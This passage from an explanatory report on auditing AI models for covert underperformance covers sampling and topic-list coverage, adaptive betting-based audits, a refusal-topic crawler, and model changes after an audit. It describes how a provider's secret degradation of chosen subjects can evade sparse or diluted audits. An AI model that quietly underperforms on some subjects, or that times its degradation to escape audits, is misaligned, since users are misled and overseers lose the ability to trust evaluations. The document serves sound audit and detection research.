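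Those null results are weak evidence of sound performance. In simulations at the same sample sizes, Repantis and colleagues confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time, and reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 to 47 points. Half the simulated questions had the property, whereas a single subject would usually account for far fewer. Their threshold method also raised more false alarms than Benjamini–Hochberg when no pattern existed, so an auditor would do better to adopt their practice of holding back questions but set the threshold with Benjamini–Hochberg.

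Such corrections don't account for subjects that are simply hard. The example assumes 80% accuracy on every subject, but a subject on which an honest model scores 60% would trigger the flag 24% of the time, and retesting would often flag it again. A finely divided list contains many such subjects, which a broad entry would average out. The auditor therefore needs a comparison for each subject, such as a rival model's answers to the same questions, which roughly doubles the work of asking and scoring.

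Writing the questions may take more time than anything else. If an expert takes 15 minutes to write and check one question (an invented figure), 600 questions take 150 hours and 200,000 take 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work. Thinking of 20 distinct questions is also harder for a narrow subject than for a broad field. A language model can write them quickly, but someone still has to check the reference answers, since errors in them would make performance look degraded on subjects where it is sound.

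Narrow subjects also have blurrier boundaries. Most people would agree on whether a question belongs to computing, but they might disagree on whether it concerns pretraining pipelines or the infrastructure for running them. Suppose 30% of the questions filed under the degraded subject belong to neighbouring subjects that are not degraded. The expected score then rises from 40% to 52%, and the chance of a flag falls from 87% to 52%. Misfiled questions thus partly restore the dilution that the auditor removed by splitting the entry.

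### Splitting entries that look suspicious

One compromise is to start with a broad list and split only the entries that look suspicious. This works if the provider has degraded enough subjects in an entry to lower its score noticeably. Suppose the auditor asks 20 questions about each of the 100 entries and splits the ten with the lowest scores. If the provider has degraded 30 of the 100 subjects in one entry, the entry's expected score is 68%, and it has about an even chance of being among the ten. If only one subject is degraded, the chance is about 11%, barely above the 10% chance if the auditor picked ten entries at random.

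Low scores are therefore a poor guide to which entry to split. Individual wrong answers are more useful, provided the auditor has recorded the subject of each question. An auditor with 600 questions could ask one about each of 120 single subjects, expect about 24 wrong answers, and use the other 480 questions to ask 20 more about each of those 24 subjects. The chance of catching the degraded subject would then be 0.63%, compared with 0.26% for asking 20 questions about each of 30 subjects. The chance is still tiny, but the improvement requires no extra questions.

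*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tests a related strategy on two safety benchmarks. The method samples a small number of answers to every prompt, learns which features go with failure, and then ranks the prompts that have not failed yet. The top 10% of these contained 25.4% of the failures that later appeared in one model and 18.7% in another, compared with the 10% expected from random choice. The gain depends on failing prompts resembling one another, so the method would have little to learn from if a provider weakened one isolated subject.

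The auditor also has to decide how to split an entry. Chen and colleagues gave a language model the questions and their reference answers, but not the tested models' answers, and had it propose several ways to divide the questions, such as by topic or by the type of reasoning required. They kept the division that made each model's scores most consistent within groups and the differences between models largest, then divided the groups again. They built the resulting tree of groups on 1,500 questions from each benchmark and checked it on another 1,500. The ranking of weak groups was similar in both halves, with correlations of 0.70 to 1.00. But the method requires a minimum number of questions in every group, and 1,500 random questions from the invented frame would include an average of only 0.15 questions about the degraded subject.

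A tree also lets the auditor examine several levels at once. *CRAFT* (2026) arranges 20,443 pairs of prompts and marking criteria in six levels. In its example, a general weakness in regulatory reasoning shows up in a broad group, while trouble with anti-avoidance rules in cross-border tax shows up only at a lower level. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) reports that EvalTree, another tree-based method, flags any branch where even the upper end of the confidence interval for accuracy is below a threshold. Testing every branch adds comparisons, which leads to more false alarms.

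Adaptive testing creates another statistical problem. An auditor who keeps asking questions until a result looks bad will eventually get one, even from an honest model. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets auditors choose each question based on earlier answers, and stop at any time, without raising the rate of false alarms.

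Their method treats each answer as a bet against the model. In the invented example, the auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that accuracy is 40% instead of 80%. A wrong answer is three times as likely at 40% accuracy (60% against 20%), so it triples the stake. A correct answer is half as likely, so it halves the stake. On a sound subject, the average result of a bet is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the stake isn't expected to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter when the auditor stops. Three wrong answers in a row at the start would raise the stake to 27. On the degraded subject, reaching 20 would typically take about eight questions.

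Searching for the degraded subject makes the bet much harder to win, because each question about a sound subject tends to shrink the stake. Zhou and colleagues reduce this loss by dividing the initial stake among many possible starting points, so that some of it is still left to bet if the auditor finds the degraded subject late. If the auditor divides the stake equally among 600 starting points, the share assigned to the right one must grow 12,000-fold to reach 20 times the initial stake. That takes about 25 questions on the degraded subject instead of eight.

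One test of the method used science questions and a simulated weakness in chemistry. A program predicted where the model would do badly, updated its predictions after each answer, and chose the next question accordingly. It found the weakness more often than designs fixed in advance, including one that sampled evenly from known groups. The fixed designs frequently passed models that had a planted failure. An auditor who already knew the location of the weakness needed only 15 to 25 answers.

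In a second test, they audited a system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to focus on the weak categories without being given the categories.

The method is of limited use against covert underperformance because it tests only whether groups above a chosen minimum share of the questions reach a target score. In the experiments, that minimum was 5%. The degraded subject in the invented frame makes up only 0.01% of the questions, so it would lower the score of a 5% group containing it by just 0.08 points. An auditor could set a far lower minimum, but would then have to search among far more groups.

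The method also looks for poor performance, whatever the cause. The clinical system scored 58% in one category although nobody had tampered with it. An adaptive auditor would do most of its testing there, while a strong subject that the provider had moderately weakened went untested. Scoring each answer against a rival model's answer to the same question would direct the search towards unexplained differences instead.

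A pass in an adaptive audit is harder to interpret than a failure. Zhou and colleagues prove that no adaptive audit can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has asked a number of questions fixed in advance. Even then, a pass means only that this auditor's strategy did not find a failure. It is evidence about the whole model if the strategy would eventually find any failure that exists, and they warn against broad claims of robustness based on weak auditors.

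An auditor who combines this kind of search with a random draw has to calculate the bound on the degraded share from the random questions alone. The same applies when the auditor uses some draws to check suspicions.

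## Measuring and repairing gaps in the list

Splitting broad entries doesn't help with subjects missing from the list. For the bound on the whole target population, the auditor needs to estimate how many subjects are missing from evidence that wasn't used to build the list.

### Sorting new requests into the list

The simplest method is to take a random sample of requests and try to place each one in an entry. If 60 out of 500 fit no entry, the estimated undercoverage is 12% of requests, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 15%. A cautious auditor would use the 15% in the bound. Sorting 2,000 requests instead of 500 would halve the interval's width.

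This assumes that the sample represents the target population and is independent of the list. If the sample came from the same log used to build the list, nearly all of its requests would fit, no matter what the list lacked. A provider could also choose which requests to hand over, so volunteers' chat histories or a public log that the auditor has not yet used are safer sources.

Careless sorting also hides gaps. Someone in a hurry may file a question about machine learning chips under "consumer electronics" because it is the nearest entry. If sorters force 30% of the unlisted requests into an entry, a true gap of 12% looks like 8.4%. Telling sorters to look for requests that fit no entry helps. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology describes checks in 1966 on homes that interviewers for a US household survey had recorded as vacant. The checkers found that about 10% of these homes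 were occupied when they concentrated on coverage errors, compared with only about 3% in the preceding months, when coverage was not their focus.

Comparing totals can't replace sorting the individual entries. The 1982 US Census of Agriculture missed 3.1% of farms by classifying them as something else and counted about 3.7% too many by classifying other places as farms, so the two errors nearly cancelled out in the total. Similarly, a topic list can have a plausible number of entries because duplicates and obsolete subjects offset the missing ones.

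### Counting the subjects that occur once

An auditor who built the list from a log of requests can use the same log to estimate how much it missed. The method, which comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, divides the number of subjects that occur exactly once by the total number of requests. If 1,200 subjects occur once in a log of 10,000 requests, about 12% of all requests concern subjects that the log doesn't contain.

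This is because a request picked at random from the log has a 12% chance of being on a subject that appears in none of the other 9,999. A new request from the same users should have about the same chance of being on a subject missing from the log.

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that requests are independent and that future ones will come from the same mix. But people ask about the same subject repeatedly. If one engineer asks ten questions about chip design, that subject no longer counts as occurring once, and the estimate falls, even though a log without that engineer would have missed the subject. Keeping only one request per user reduces this problem but shrinks the sample. Nothing corrects for subjects that people start asking about only after the log ends.

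The estimate also depends on how narrowly the auditor labels the requests. Narrower labels produce more subjects that occur only once, which raises the estimate. The 12% therefore applies only to a list whose subjects are equally narrow.

Published clusters can't be used for this purpose because the minimum cluster size removes every subject that occurs once, so the formula would return zero however much was missing. An auditor without the full log could ask the provider how many subjects occurred once, which the provider can answer without disclosing anything about any user.

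The estimate covers requests, and a regulator may want to know how many subjects are missing. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum, using the number of subjects that occur once (f₁) and twice (f₂):

f₁² / (2f₂)

If 400 subjects occur twice, at least about 1,800 are missing from the log. The true number could be far higher, because thousands of extremely rare subjects would barely affect either count.

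### Comparing two lists

Suppose one list has 800 subjects, another has 500, and 400 appear on both. The second list contains half of the subjects on the first. If it also contains half of all subjects, there must be 1,000 in total. The two lists have 900 different subjects between them, so 100 are on neither. Under this assumption, the total is always the product of the two lists' sizes divided by the number of subjects on both. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, then check how many in a second catch are already marked.

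Chance alone would move the estimated total by only about 30 either way. A much bigger concern is the assumption that being on one list makes a subject no more or less likely to be on the other. The committee warns that administrative records usually don't meet this assumption. Suppose there are really 1,500 subjects, but 500 of them appear in no public source and both compilers worked from public sources. The formula would still give about 1,000, and the auditor would think the combined list missed 10% of subjects when it actually missed 40%.

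Two language models trained on much the same web pages are likely to produce this underestimate, as are any two lists that favour well-known subjects. In the second case, the auditor can reduce the error by applying the formula separately to well-known and obscure subjects. Overestimates are easier to notice. A list of job tasks and a list of rivers barely overlap, so the formula would give an absurdly large total. Overlooked matches also inflate the estimate. Missing 50 of the 400 matches would raise it from 1,000 to 1,143.

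### Making the list again

Survey organisations often check a list of homes by sending a second person to list the same streets. An auditor can do the same by picking some branches of the topic list at random and having a second team list their subjects from scratch. If the second team finds 480 subjects and 60 of them are not on the original list, the estimated undercoverage is 12.5%. As with other comparisons of two lists, the estimate is too low if both teams miss the same subjects. But both teams can follow the same rules about granularity, and because the branches are chosen at random, the auditor can apply the result to the whole list.

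Two lists can have similar totals but contain different items. For a US housing survey, office staff independently relisted several hundred areas. In the first 192 areas compared line by line, the number of homes was similar, but fewer than 90% of the homes appeared on both lists. (These areas were mostly small and rural, so the figure may not hold elsewhere.) The largest problem was homes without a house number, because the two listers described them differently and nobody could match the descriptions. Subjects on a topic list have no identifying numbers either, so some apparent gaps will only be differences in wording.

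The second team should not see the first list. The dissertation *Errors in Housing Unit Listing and their Effects on Survey Estimates* found that people who update an existing list tend to leave its errors in place. Statistics Canada had people check existing lists of 46,857 homes, and they found only 1.5% missing, which may well be too low for this reason. The dissertation also found that two experienced listers produce different lists of the same area, though the omissions seemed fairly random and would hardly have changed the survey results. An auditor can't assume that omissions are random or harmless, because a provider may omit a subject on purpose.

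Whoever compiles the list should not also have to write the questions, because someone who dreads writing 20 questions on chip design has a reason to leave it off. The committee mentions a similar conflict for interviewers who come across a basement flat whose only occupant is rarely at home. If they list the flat, they will probably fail to get an interview, which counts against them, and nobody is likely to find out if they omit it.

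### Combining lists without merging them

The obvious way to repair a large gap is to add another list. Merging two long lists is laborious, but the auditor can draw from both without merging them if they can look up whether each subject drawn is also on the other list. With the lists of 800 and 500, the auditor draws some subjects from the first, then draws from the second and discards any that are also on the first. Each subject can then enter the sample through only one list. About four in five draws from the second list are discarded, but this happens before the auditor asks any questions. If there really are 1,000 subjects, undercoverage falls from 20% with the first list alone to 10% with both.

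A subject gets two chances of selection if the auditor doesn't notice that it is on both lists, and none if it is only on the second list but the auditor wrongly believes it is also on the first. Wrongly excluding a subject is the worse error here, so the auditor should keep subjects on the second list when a match is in doubt.

When lists don't overlap, auditors don't need to check whether a subject on one list also appears on another. The US National Cancer Institute has selected people under 65 from driving licence records and people over 65 from the records of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people. An auditor could likewise take all medicines from a drug register and remove medicines from every other list.

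### Drawing from a space

Agricultural statisticians have lists of farmers, but those lists are nearly always incomplete. They therefore also divide the land into parcels, draw some at random and look for every farm on them. The full set of parcels is called an area frame. Every farm is on some land, so no farm is outside the frame. To check that no land is missing, the statisticians add up the parcels in each US state, and the total has to be within 0.5% of the published area. Searching parcels is expensive, so the US Department of Agriculture uses the list for most of its sample and the parcels to cover farms that the list lacks.

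Telephone surveys use a different space, the set of possible phone numbers. A space can have its own gap, and the gap may mostly affect one group. Dialing numbers at random reaches the unlisted ones that a directory omits, but it misses households without a telephone, which were about 7% of US households in the 1980s. The committee reports that a survey of preschool children by this method would have left out almost a third of those living in poverty.

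Auditors have no map of all topics. The numerical representations that language models use for text form a space, but most points in it correspond to no sentence that anyone would write, and it has no published area to check against. A grid seems more practical. An auditor could cross 40 fields with 12 kinds of task (such as explaining, designing and repairing) and ten kinds of user to make 4,800 cells, then draw cells at random and have people list every subject they can find in each. For the cell that combines electrical engineering, designing and employees of an AI company, people would probably list machine learning chips, which are easy to miss in a library classification.

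The same exercise measures the gap in an existing list. Suppose the auditor draws 100 cells, finds ten subjects in each, and 120 of the 1,000 are not on the list. The estimated undercoverage is again 12%. Subjects in the same cell resemble one another, so with the similarity of 0.2 used earlier, the 1,000 subjects give about as much information as 357 independent ones, and the interval runs from about 9% to 15%. The grid still depends on people thinking of the subjects that belong in each cell, whereas someone searching a parcel of land can see the farms on it.

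### Nominations from users

Surveys can learn about people who are hard to reach by asking others who know them. In a North Carolina study of recent deaths, interviewers who visited only the homes where people had last lived missed 29% of the deaths. Visiting only relatives' homes missed 22%, and combining the two methods missed 15%. An auditor could similarly ask people what they, their colleagues and their friends use the model for. For example, a former colleague may know what a chip designer's work involves even if the designer's employer forbids sharing chat histories.

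The auditor should ask people about their use of the AI rather than about bad answers, because users may not notice covert underperformance. Some people will still have reasons to keep quiet. Researchers think households leave some men out of US surveys because admitting the men live there could reduce the household's income. Employees with confidentiality agreements may be just as reluctant to mention their projects. Others may not know the answer. When agricultural statisticians, instead of calling at every house, asked residents whether any neighbours farmed, they missed 5.4% of farms in 1986 and 6.3% in 1987.

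Nominations favour subjects that many people know about. This does no harm if the auditor uses the nominations only to add entries and then draws from the completed list. If the auditor draws directly from the nominations, a subject's chance of selection depends on how many people could have named it, which the auditor would need to find out for each subject.

### Asking the model

The auditor can also try to find out from the model which subjects it treats differently. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) does this for refusals, using a crawler that gets a model to name subjects it avoids and then uses each one to find others. After removing near-duplicates, the crawler has the model write six requests about each subject and counts the subject as refused if the model turns down at least half of them. Another language model then groups the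 refused subjects into topics.

One test of the crawler used Tulu-3-8B, a small open model whose published training data shows 36 topics it learned to refuse. According to the paper's abstract, the crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the paper's table adds up to 30, which also fits the success rate of 0.83 given in the text. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 and took fewer prompts, so the crawler had only a small advantage on this model. Most of the topics both methods missed were kinds of conversation, such as a user sharing a dream, and an ordinary subject list would probably have missed those too.

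The crawler did better on DeepSeek-R1-70B, where it found refusals on subjects that are politically sensitive in China and direct questioning found none. Rager and colleagues also tried it on R1-1776, a version of that model that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove political censorship. Perplexity had tested R1-1776 with a fixed set of questions and found no censorship. The crawler found ten groups of topics that the model refused after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to reduce the computing resources needed to run it. The full-precision version refused none of the ten.

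This supports crawling less than it seems to, because the fixed questions might have exposed the refusals if Perplexity had tested the quantized version with them. The company had evaluated the full-precision version, but a Perplexity engineer confirmed that its service ran the quantized one. Perplexity had corrected the problem by 8 April 2025. The case is clearer evidence that auditors should test the version that users get.

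The crawler can find refusals that come from training because the model that learned to refuse is also the model that lists the subjects. It would be much less likely to find silent underperformance triggered by an outside classifier. The model may contain no information about which requests the classifier flags, in which case asking it for a list would not reveal them. Even if the crawler came across an affected subject by chance, its test looks only for refusals and would miss a slightly worse answer. An auditor could instead compare the model's answers with a rival model's, but the crawler would still have nothing to guide it to the affected subjects.

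The method also needs a kind of control over the model's output that Anthropic's API offered at the time but OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's did not. It can't show whether a developer intended a refusal. Still, it can start from one generic phrase and find subjects that nobody suspected, which the auditor can add to the list or test directly.

### Keeping the list up to date

All these repairs become outdated as people start asking about new things. US statisticians update their main file of employers every quarter and check the industry codes of a different third of the firms each year. An auditor could likewise add new subjects every quarter and recheck a third of the entries each year. Marking obsolete subjects as inactive is better than deleting them, because later auditors can then see which subjects earlier draws could have selected.

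Auditors need a source of new subjects to keep the list current. The US Census Bureau finds new homes by sampling building permits, but in 1985 permits missed about a quarter of new mobile homes. Drug approvals and software releases are the closest equivalents for audit topics, and they would miss any technique that spreads informally.

Auditors can also reach new subjects between updates. They keep the list in a fixed order and, after drawing an entry, look for unlisted subjects that belong between it and the next entry. They also test any they find, so each has the same chance of selection as the entry before it. Surveys have used this procedure to reach new homes, although the committee notes that it may find only some of them.

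Each version of the list needs a closing date, however the auditor updates it. The US Department of Agriculture freezes its lists on 1 June and uses them for a year. An auditor who does the same can say exactly which subjects an audit could have covered.

### When the model changes

An old audit result can become invalid even when the list is up to date, because the provider can change the model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured this by repeating one audit over 13 months. Language models acted as a venture capital investor, deciding whether to fund a start-up and how much to give it. The founders differed only in their names, which suggested gender and origin, and in their universities. The audit used 248,400 model calls, made in September 2025 and in September and October 2026.

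A year after the first round, two of its four models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under its old identifier. The prompts were identical byte for byte, but the pattern of nine effects had changed (p = 0.005 for all nine together). For example, the advantage of having attended an elite university had shrunk by about a fifth.

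The evidence for a change in GPT-4.1 is moderate. No single effect passed the study's stricter test after correction for multiple comparisons. In 2025 the researcher did not record the model name the service returned, and the outputs can't show whether OpenAI replaced the model or changed how it ran. A second run, five weeks after the first 2026 run, gave very similar results. This makes ordinary variation a less likely explanation, but one repeat can't rule it out.

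The advantage for elite universities appeared in every run of every model, though its size varied. Facchini concludes that such a bias belongs to the whole class of models and persists even after measurements of it go out of date. There is less reason to expect findings about covert underperformance to last, because a provider can switch it on for one subject the day after an audit ends without changing its other models.

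Auditors can't count on a warning either. The providers in the study promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. In the two cases where the study could compare promised and actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of six. No public contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. A system can also change while its weights stay the same. Anthropic brought Claude Fable 5 back on 1 July 2026 with the same weights but a new safety filter, so an audit from early June would have tested a different system.

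A fixed expiry date therefore makes little sense on its own. Facchini recommends recording which version gave each answer, and auditing again whenever the provider announces a retirement, redirects requests or changes the version record. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions fail. It also proposes combining occasional deep assessments, continuous automatic monitoring, and reviews after major changes.

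Neither proposal deals fully with a change that the provider keeps secret. Spreading the draws over time would partly help. An auditor with 300 draws a year could make 25 a month, which would give some chance of catching a restriction introduced in March. But even with perfect detection, 25 draws that find no degradation only limit the degraded share of the list to about 11%, compared with 1% for 300 draws in a single month. The choice depends on whether the auditor is more worried about small restrictions or new ones.

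### Reporting the list

Under the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, a financial auditor looking for unrecorded items must sample from a source that includes them. To find unrecorded sales, for instance, the auditor selects shipping documents and checks that each one led to an entry in the sales ledger. Sorting new requests into a topic list can reveal missing topics in the same way, because it starts with the requests and checks whether the list covers them. When auditors rely on information the company produced, PCAOB standards also require them to test its accuracy and completeness, or the company's controls over both. A topic auditor who uses a provider's log should do similar tests or report that they were impossible.

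The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology wants every published study to discuss what it excluded, because readers may otherwise assume the list was adequate. When a gap is too expensive to close, auditors should narrow their claim to what the list covers. Researchers planning a US survey of trucks found that state registration records did not include every truck in use, so they redefined it as a survey of registered trucks. Similarly, an auditor who can't reach business customers should report on consumer requests and say so in the title.

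Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure for audit reports, covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. For a topic audit, the scope section could include a statement like the following, with invented details.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Target population | Requests in English to the provider's consumer app between January and June 2026 |
| System tested | The version that the app served from 6 to 24 July 2026. We recorded the version name with every answer. The findings lapse if the provider changes the model, its filters or its default settings. |
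| Frame | 4,200 entries from a classification of work tasks, lists by three language models from different companies, and a public log. We closed the list on 1 July 2026. |
| Exclusions | Instructions for making weapons, which we count as undercoverage. We kept all other questions about chemistry and biology. We did not test combinations of entries. |
| Weighting | Each entry's share of 20,000 requests from paid volunteers, with a small minimum so that every entry had some chance of selection |
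| Granularity | In a check of 100 entries, the average entry covered three subjects and the broadest covered 15. We asked 20 questions per entry and spread them over its subjects. |
| Estimated undercoverage | 12% of requests (95% interval: 9% to 15%). We sorted 500 requests from other volunteers, who played no part in building the list. |

An auditor can publish this statement without revealing the entries. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the unredacted report to the company's board, but a topic auditor who intends to use the list again should leave the entries out of the board's copy.
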